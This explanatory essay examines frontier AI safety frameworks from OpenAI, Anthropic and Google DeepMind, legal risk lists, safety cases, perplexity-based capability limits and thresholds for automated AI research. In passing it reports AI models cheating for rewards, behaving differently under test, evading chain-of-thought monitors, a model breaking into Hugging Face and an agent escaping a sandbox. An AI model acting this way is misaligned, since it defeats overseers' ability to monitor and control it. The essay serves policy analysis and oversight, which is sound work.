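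Stein-Perlman, though a critic of the revision, thought its new structure made more sense and that OpenAI was thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. He welcomed the Research Categories and the attention to misalignment during internal use, which the first framework had covered in one sentence. He also agreed with dropping persuasion, at least in the sense of changing people's views, though he worried somewhat more about manipulation and deception.

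His main complaint was about how much evidence OpenAI would need before going ahead. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't define "sufficiently," so a developer could apply the phrase to almost any level of danger. He also found some thresholds vague, and could not tell whether the High level for biology meant helping one novice in ten thousand or all of them. The High level for cybersecurity requires a model to automate attacks, although a model might make human attackers far more effective long before it could do that. He did not assume that OpenAI had put every threshold out of reach, and thought the High level for self-improvement was not too high.

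Adler pointed out that the revised framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose. Extra training can bring out an ability that the standard version does not show, and a test that misses the ability will place the model below a threshold it should be above. Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was happy overall that it had updated the document. Stein-Perlman adds that OpenAI had never followed the old requirement. If so, the revision brought the written rule into line with a practice that was already weaker.

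The other experts who spoke to Goldman and Kahn disagreed mostly about persuasion. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, came closest to making the general charge. She said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. She was describing a possible trend, which one revision could not establish. She also valued that OpenAI published its thinking at all.

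### What the framework guarantees

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the text more systematically in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for its users, and treated the framework as the object. They labelled each relevant passage by how strongly it pushed someone towards an action. A passage can allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. People can work around a request, but not around a demand or a refusal. Coggins and colleagues applied these labels to the framework's three main decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

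The critics also compared the dangers OpenAI chose with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 1,600 risks from published research into 24 categories. The framework requests some evaluation in three of these categories and some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the remaining 18. It requires evaluation in none of them, because OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. The board may reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require it to.

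This supports the title's claim, but the standard is extremely demanding. Coggins and colleagues note that the framework is materially just a PDF file. On that view, no voluntary policy could demand anything, so the result applies to every company's framework and can't show that OpenAI's is unusually weak. The count of categories also makes the list look narrower than it is, because the 24 include environmental harm, AI welfare and unequal performance across groups, which OpenAI never meant this document to cover. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one document and did not systematically analyse how it interacts with regulation.

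Their criticism of OpenAI's selection criteria is more useful. They argue that an ability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or sudden in its effects. If so, OpenAI's criteria select the dangers that best suit a threshold-based policy, which may not be the largest dangers. Even for weapons, the framework does not call for evaluating whether a model could help develop lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

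### Safety-washing and the replies to it

Some critics suspect that frameworks are partly for show. Safety-washing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means using the appearance of safety work to win trust or avoid regulation. Coggins and colleagues suggest that the industry's voluntary commitments may be an attempt to pre-empt outside regulation. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions.

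Gallagher reaches a similar conclusion without accusing anyone of bad faith. She expects commitments to weaken, whatever anyone intends, because companies write their own rules, judge their own compliance, and lose ground to rivals if they slow down. She also gives an example that looks more like safety-washing. Anthropic endorsed a California law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, then wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply with it. The example is suggestive, but lawyers often advise companies to promise less when breaking a promise carries a penalty. Internal messages showing that staff chose a threshold for its publicity value would be far stronger evidence, and none of these critics cites any.

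Readers can't tell a developer's motive from its framework, because a sincere developer and a cynical one could publish the same text. Developers' accounts of their aims do suggest another explanation. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he hoped voluntary policies would become a "floor" for regulation if governments had the will to act. If they didn't, he thought these policies might be the best anyone could get. He argues that commitments need not be ironclad to influence policy. Hoping to shape regulation in this way is close to the opposite of safety-washing, although a company that can loosen its policy whenever it likes has given regulators a weak starting point.

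Developers can also reply that they publish their changes, so anyone can criticise them. Nearly all the criticism here relies on documents that the companies chose to release, and Anthropic's policy includes a dated list of its versions. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports but came to value them because they revealed alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. But a company can still ignore the criticism, and its account of the changes may be incomplete. Mowshowitz warned that the list of changes in OpenAI's 2025 framework left some out, so readers had to compare the two versions themselves.

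The most common reply is that a young science has to revise its rules. OpenAI expected to learn as it went from its first framework onwards, and Anthropic presented its 2026 rewrite as the product of more than two years' experience. Revisions will naturally come when models approach a threshold, because that is when developers learn whether the threshold makes sense. But that is also when crossing it starts to look burdensome, so it is hard to infer the reason for a revision from its timing.

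The direction of the changes is more informative. If developers are honestly learning, they should sometimes find that a rule was too lax and tighten it. OpenAI did so when it added safeguards against misalignment in 2025 and greatly expanded its monitoring in 2026. But it also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety standards. The record is mixed, and the loosened rules include some of the most expensive to follow, as the weaker claim predicts.

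By August 2026 Mowshowitz no longer took thresholds literally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he expected the developer to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expected developers to act if a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and he thought Anthropic and OpenAI had recently made good decisions about what to release. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they could never risk writing strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to cross it, and he thinks developers should honour some thresholds even when this requires real sacrifice and they have come to think the thresholds foolish.

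## Lists set by law, overall risk reports and limits on general capability

A developer that chooses which risks its framework covers can leave out inconvenient ones, and several groups have tried to fix this. Legislators in Europe, California and New York have written lists of risks that companies cannot shorten. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to rely more on arguments about a whole model or training run. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed a limit on general capability that would apply regardless of the risk.

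### Dangers named by law

The European Union has the longest of the legal lists. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 details how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act. The European Commission can fine these developers under the Act from August 2026.

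The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

A signatory must also divide each of these risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the developer's current model has reached. But the developer writes the tiers and decides how high to set each one. For a risk outside the four, it may use another measure if tiers are not suitable.

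OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and the way it comes about. A model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. It must also do one of the following:

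- give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Persuasion is missing from this list. A model that helped a party swing an election would not qualify, however large the effect, though one that acted on its own to trick people out of a billion dollars might, because theft by deception counts as theft.

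The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a higher threshold: death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars of damage. The harm had to come through a CBRN weapon, or through a model that committed the equivalent of a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it was set to take effect in January 2027. New York's list does not include persuasion either.

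California's SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. The company still decides what to promise and in which document. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the law. Its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in a different document, the *Preparedness Framework*, which California would find harder to enforce.

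These laws also apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. California adds later fine-tuning to the total, so a few may still be covered. But if a developer can build a leading model below the threshold, even a complete list of dangers might not apply to it.

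### What OpenAI did with the legal list

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* a year after dropping persuasion from its own list, so the document is a good test of what a list set by law can achieve. The table compares the new document's tiers with the thresholds OpenAI already had.

| Danger | Legal source | Tiers in the 2026 document | Earlier OpenAI threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
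| Cyber offence | EU Code and SB 53 | Three | High and Critical |
| CBRN | EU Code and SB 53 | Three, for biological and chemical threats only | High and Critical, for the same threats |
| Loss of control | EU Code and SB 53 | Three, exploratory except for self-improvement | High and Critical, for self-improvement only |
| Harmful manipulation | EU Code only | None | None since 2025 |

OpenAI has firm tiers for the dangers where it already had thresholds, but not for manipulation. It defines manipulation, with influence operations and election interference as examples, but does not describe any level of ability. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three dangers, and writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The text under the manipulation heading refers to "this risk tier", although OpenAI has not written one.

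OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release may be sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires signatories to set measurable tiers as well as safeguards. Much depends on whether the European Commission accepts this approach.

The list had more effect on the coverage of loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception. The second tier in the legal document, however, describes a model that does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. A model in the third tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

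OpenAI had not described such tiers in its main framework. Each tier combines general competence with stealth, and OpenAI does not separate the part about self-improvement, which is settled, from the rest, which is exploratory. If a model matched human experts but showed no ability to evade monitors, it would be unclear whether the model had reached the second tier.

Even the firm tiers have weaker consequences than the thresholds they resemble, because reaching a tier does not by itself require a particular response. OpenAI instead considers the risk that remains after safeguards, using the tiers as part of the evidence, and does not deploy a model if it judges that risk unacceptable. This rule also covers manipulation, but it is hard to see how OpenAI could reject a model on that ground as long as it has no method for estimating the risk from manipulation.

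The document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so only this narrow clause could apply in a similar case.

The main weakness of a legal list is therefore that legislators name the risks but developers still set the thresholds. A regulator could set the thresholds itself, but it would face the same measurement problems and would probably revise them more slowly.

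Supporters of legal lists can reply that listing a risk has some value. OpenAI chose to remove persuasion from its own framework, but it cannot remove manipulation from the framework it keeps under the Code while the Code is in force. It must reassess that framework at least once a year, and the Code requires it to write a plan to correct any failure to comply. The Code may also have influenced other companies. Google DeepMind added its threshold for harmful manipulation two months after the Code appeared and used the same term, though Flynn and colleagues attribute the addition to the company's own research.

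### Google DeepMind's lower levels

A developer can also keep its own list and add lower levels to it, as Google DeepMind did with its Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026. Flynn and colleagues announced these levels but did not name the domains that have them or any safeguard that a model must have when it reaches a level.

A level that triggers only more evaluation does not bind the developer. But because crossing it places little burden on the company, the company has little reason to deny that a model has crossed it. Lower levels also provide the early warning that OpenAI gave up when it abolished its Low and Medium grades. Outsiders benefit from this warning only if Google DeepMind publishes which models have reached the lower levels.

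### Anthropic's dropped pause and its Risk Reports

Anthropic moved furthest from the idea that a developer should stop when a model crosses a threshold. Its earlier policy implied that it would stop training and releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

GovAI traces the history of an exception to the old promise. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still believed the promise was firm, and Anthropic did not correct them.

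GovAI argues that the rewrite also changed Anthropic's starting point. The company used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if its competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. For example, the old policy envisaged protecting future models against theft by states, but the new one only recommends this to the industry. However, Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective protections if it could do so at a similar cost.

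Anthropic's reasons bear on whether thresholds can work. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

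Anthropic had originally hoped, as one purpose of the policy, to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. But the results left its own staff unsure, and it found that it could not make a convincing public case from them.

The higher levels would also have required safeguards that one company might never manage alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which concluded that no one can currently secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic considered defining its higher levels so that it could easily comply, which critics accuse developers of doing, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It instead dropped the obligation openly, which was more honest, but the company is still no longer bound by it.

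Anthropic now relies more on its Risk Reports, which assess overall risk, whereas a threshold deals with one ability at a time. The assessment is based on what the models can do, how that could lead to harm and which safeguards are in place. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model that the company thinks could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Anthropic must explain why it went ahead with the models and describe any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry. According to GovAI, no other frontier company explains such decisions in a structured way.

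The reports assess both overall risk and marginal risk, which is what one developer adds to the danger that already exists. Suppose five companies offer models that would be equally useful to someone building a weapon. Withdrawing any one model would barely reduce the danger, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even if the five models together had made an attack much more likely. A report of marginal risk alone would omit that increase. Assessing both lets Anthropic warn that the risk from the whole industry is too high, even while it continues to develop its own models.

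The main weakness of a Risk Report is that nothing in it forces the company to stop. GovAI points out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. GovAI doubts that a report would have the same effect if Anthropic found the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. Anthropic also writes the report, sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review only under narrow conditions.

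A risk report can cover more dangers than a set of thresholds, but someone still has to choose which ones to include. Anthropic's rewrite removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy, along with references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing even though they were never a formal category. GovAI found no explanation in the policy and guessed that Anthropic now thinks these dangers are unlikely to be catastrophic.

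GovAI nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably than it had at first. It thought Anthropic had three options. Anthropic could keep the promise, pause and fall behind; keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk; or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI thought the third option was best, partly because it had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

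This is a good argument against keeping a promise that nobody intends to honour, but Anthropic could have replaced the promise with firmer commitments than it did. GovAI suggests minimum staffing or spending for Anthropic's safety goals, and board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability level. These commitments would burden the company far less than a pause, and outsiders could still check them.

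### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. Google DeepMind requires something similar only once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, whereas OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 cover every frontier reinforcement learning run.

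OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that engineers did not design and may not foresee.

The guidelines are nevertheless quite specific, as 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them. The documentation should cover three safeguards:

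- Alignment training. Staff and AI agents check the training data and repair faulty exercises, so that the model does not learn to earn rewards by cheating. They also track whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.
- Containment. OpenAI isolates the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and secures the research systems around it. Testers keep trying to break out, and the company keeps records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
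- Monitoring. Automated systems watch for known kinds of misbehaviour and raise alerts, which staff must acknowledge within a set time.

A colleague outside the team that wrote the case then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is held accountable for the safety case in performance reviews.

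Two of the rules would pause training without anyone deciding that a model had reached a dangerous level. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if it discovers something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. These triggers avoid the problem of vague capability thresholds, because it is easier to agree on whether someone acknowledged an alert in time than on whether a model can attack "hardened" targets.

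Safety cases, like Risk Reports, cover only the failures their writers thought of. Mowshowitz made this criticism of the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's August report. The dissent report helps because a second person may think of something the first one missed, but that person works for the same company, as do the leaders with a veto. The guidelines would let internal oversight bodies see the cases and give auditors enough access to check them. OpenAI promises to publish its findings after it investigates a serious misalignment incident, which would show outsiders the failures but not necessarily the arguments that came before them.

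The guidelines also focus on what a model might do during training. They cover little of what a customer might do with a released model, so OpenAI would still need another rule for biological weapons or influence operations. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and until it makes them formal policy, they commit it to less than the thresholds in its existing framework do.

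### A limit on general capability

The newest proposal would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, without depending on a list of dangers. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argue for it in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

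They argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*), so their case does not depend on misalignment or any particular misuse. A general limit would address Mowshowitz's worry about unspecified dangers, because people overseeing a far more capable system cannot list everything it might do, and the limit would not require them to.

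The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already proposed industry-wide limits based on it, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). A tester gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token, meaning each word or word fragment, before seeing it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the loss and the perplexity are:

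loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, which is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely options. At one in four, the loss falls to about 1.39 and the perplexity to 4, and lower values of both mean better prediction.

Testers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Models that predict text better tend to have greater general ability. A limit on perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it still works if a developer finds a way to train an equally strong model with a tenth of the computing. McCandlish's figures for the Claude models suggest that this advantage matters in practice.

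Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own scores, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. But he argued that using it as the basis for a limit has drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would have to mitigate. He also stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other skills. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore leave a developer free to improve its models through reinforcement learning.

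Such a limit could miss much of a developer's progress, as OpenAI's history shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, so a limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The scores began to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3.

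In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much a limit would slow progress. He tracked reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, measuring how fast their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, rose at a fixed perplexity. They rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure that it does. Companies would also put more effort into training that the cap doesn't restrict, so the true slowdown could be smaller.

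Such a shift could be dangerous as well as ineffective. OpenAI wants safety cases for reinforcement learning in particular, partly because models can learn to earn rewards by cheating during that stage. A cap that moved more work to reinforcement learning would increase the need for them.

Companies' scores are also hard to compare fairly, because they depend on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 600. If one divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 240 longer ones, the first has a loss per token of 2 and a perplexity of about 7.4, while the second has a loss per token of 2.5 and a perplexity of about 12.2. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but the companies would also have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data. Mowshowitz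 notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of unseen text.

Supporters can reasonably answer most of these objections by saying that limits need not rely on perplexity alone. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits around. Mowshowitz finds it useful for following one company's models over time, even if comparisons between companies are unreliable at first.

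Choosing the level is harder. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but a perplexity score doesn't compare a model's ability with theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Without such predictions, a company cannot know in advance whether a proposed limit is low enough to be safe. A general limit also doesn't cover narrow abilities. A model trained heavily on biological data might help someone make a weapon even if it predicted ordinary text poorly.

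The proposal also does not bind anyone yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on their post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is harsh for an opening proposal, but limits that can be loosened need a rule on who may loosen them, and OpenAI has not offered one.

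OpenAI does recognise that voluntary agreement may not be enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for combining collective action by developers with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier, and promises concrete proposals soon. Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a sandbox, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Shared limits would spread that burden across the industry, which answers the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its pause.

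One proposal is to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity is not enough to determine this, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in how well they hide their actions. Developers would have to test directly for the ability to evade monitoring, and OpenAI still calls its tiers for that ability exploratory.

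## Are the lines for automated AI research set out of reach?

Legal lists, safety cases and capability limits all take time to put into practice, and automated AI research could leave developers less time to do it. Suppose a developer expects that in two years it will have a model that can help design a new biological weapon, and it needs eighteen months to build protections. If AI progress doubles in speed, the model arrives after one year and the protections are six months late. Every other danger in a framework would also arrive sooner, which is one reason Anthropic gives for testing for automated AI research before automated research in other fields.

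Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes two further worries. A country whose lead in AI kept reinforcing itself could gain sudden advantages in war and surveillance. And if models with dangerous goals did most of the research, people could lose control of civilisation. Anthropic considers automated research the threat most likely to transform the world, although its staff disagree on how likely this is. Mowshowitz thinks even this account is too mild, because AI could do unlimited harm without dangerous goals or extremely fast progress.

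### The thresholds side by side

The three companies define their thresholds by the research work a model can do, by the pace of AI progress, or by both. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework refer to effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with efficiency gains, counted as the extra computing power that would produce the same improvement.

| Developer and date | Work a model must be able to do | Pace of progress |
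|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, April 2025 | Help every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | No condition |
| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | Act as a superhuman research scientist | Or: produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind acceleration level, September 2025 | No condition | Have already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
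| Google DeepMind automation level, September 2025 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | No condition |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | Or: dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Lower level: as in 2024 | Higher level: as in 2024 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Or: dramatically accelerate it, fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
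| Anthropic, April 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost | Or: double the pace at which AI capabilities improve, through automation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The same, at up to five times the cost | Or: double the pace, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress |

OpenAI's High level is the lowest of the current lines, because a model can reach it by assisting researchers well, without replacing any of them. Anthropic's line for the pace of AI progress is much lower than OpenAI's Critical level, but crossing the Critical level has heavier consequences.

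### How Anthropic moved its line

Anthropic added its threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 because it feared that rapid, unpredictable advances could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, each with its own safeguards, but did not make either level harder for its models to reach.

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the lower level. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. It added that confidently ruling out this ability was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had reached the lower level, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from misalignment and explain how it had reduced them. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway,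 as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, dropping its promise to pause and its entry-level threshold for automated research. A model that could replace one junior researcher would have crossed the old threshold but might be far below the new one, which refers to large, top-tier teams. This revision raised the threshold more than any other did, just as Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the old one.

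Anthropic raised its threshold for automated research but also set a new one for misalignment, which has only light consequences. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, Anthropic (2026) explains that the misalignment threshold is similar in spirit to the old entry-level one and that several past models would meet it.

Readers could take "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. In the April revision, Anthropic specified the first and called the change a clarification. The original wording does favour that reading. But on the second reading, Anthropic would have been at the threshold when it published the policy, because staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 had already given a median estimate of a 100% gain in their productivity.

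In July Anthropic said it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress was steady or slowing. For example, easy ideas might run out, so that progress would fall to half its old speed without AI but stay at the old speed with it. AI would then be doubling the pace of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the trend in this case might well continue without accelerating, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI.

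This makes sense if the fear is runaway progress, but it also means a company could depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold for pace. The July change does not seem to have exempted any existing model, though. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), an article on the August Risk Report, says Anthropic found that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

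### From 9 times to 81 times

Anthropic's policy includes an example to show how much progress a doubling involves. In an ordinary year, suppose developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods 3 times as efficient. The two gains multiply:

3 × 3 = 9

A year of ordinary progress is therefore worth as much as 9 times the computing power. A second such year multiplies this by 9 again:

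9 × 9 = 81

To double the rate of progress, a developer must make two years of progress in one. If progress is normally 9-fold per year, that takes an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one, because yearly gains multiply.

The requirement may be harder to meet than it looks, because AI researchers can improve methods much faster than anyone can build data centres. If computing power still only triples in the year, efficiency must improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. At the usual rate of threefold a year, that is three years of efficiency gains in one. Automated research would therefore have to triple the pace of efficiency gains, which it affects most directly, to double the pace of overall progress.

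Anthropic also chose a demanding baseline. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models. The doubling must also plausibly be due in large part to automation and not, for instance, to hiring or buying more chips.

OpenAI's Critical level is much further away on the same scale. It requires progress at five times the ordinary speed, but only for several months. If that speed lasted a full year, the gain would be 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or about 59,000 times, compared with 9 times in an ordinary year.

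### Why a fourfold gain in productivity need not double progress

Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely but averaged about four times. The company still estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and thought the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the pace.

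One reason is limited computing power, since researchers with four times as many promising ideas still have to test them at scale on the same number of chips. Another is diminishing returns, because the easiest improvements tend to come first and each further gain takes more effort.

A simple formula shows how these limits work:

speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)^e

The exponent e, called the elasticity, measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If e were 1, a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress four times as fast. Anthropic used an estimate of e but left the number out of its system card. If e is constant and it takes a fortyfold gain to double the speed of progress, e must be about 0.19. A fourfold gain then makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

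The result changes quickly with a different elasticity. At 0.5, a fourfold productivity gain doubles progress, which would have put Mythos Preview at the threshold. At 0.4, the same gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and doubling progress would take a gain of just under sixfold. Anthropic's reasoning is sound in principle, but its conclusion depends heavily on an elasticity that outsiders cannot check. That elasticity may also change if models become better at choosing which experiments to run, because the same chips will then produce more progress and the limit on computing power will matter less.

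### Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

Anthropic had long used automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, since a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up research much. This method stopped working with Opus 4.6, which scored about as high as possible on most tasks in one internal set. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 the designer had set for an entry-level researcher.

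Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 would have a better than even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none thought so. Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. They credited it with "raw power" but not with taste or the ability to revise a plan when new information came in.

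This question was easier for a model to pass than the new threshold. A model that cannot replace one junior researcher cannot replace the entire research staff, so a "no" was strong evidence that the model could not do so. The survey provided much weaker evidence on whether the model could double the pace of progress in some other way.

In an external review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this. METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests. It also noted that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating research in a dangerous field.

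METR's most serious complaint about the survey was that its lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero, so even 16 identical answers could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

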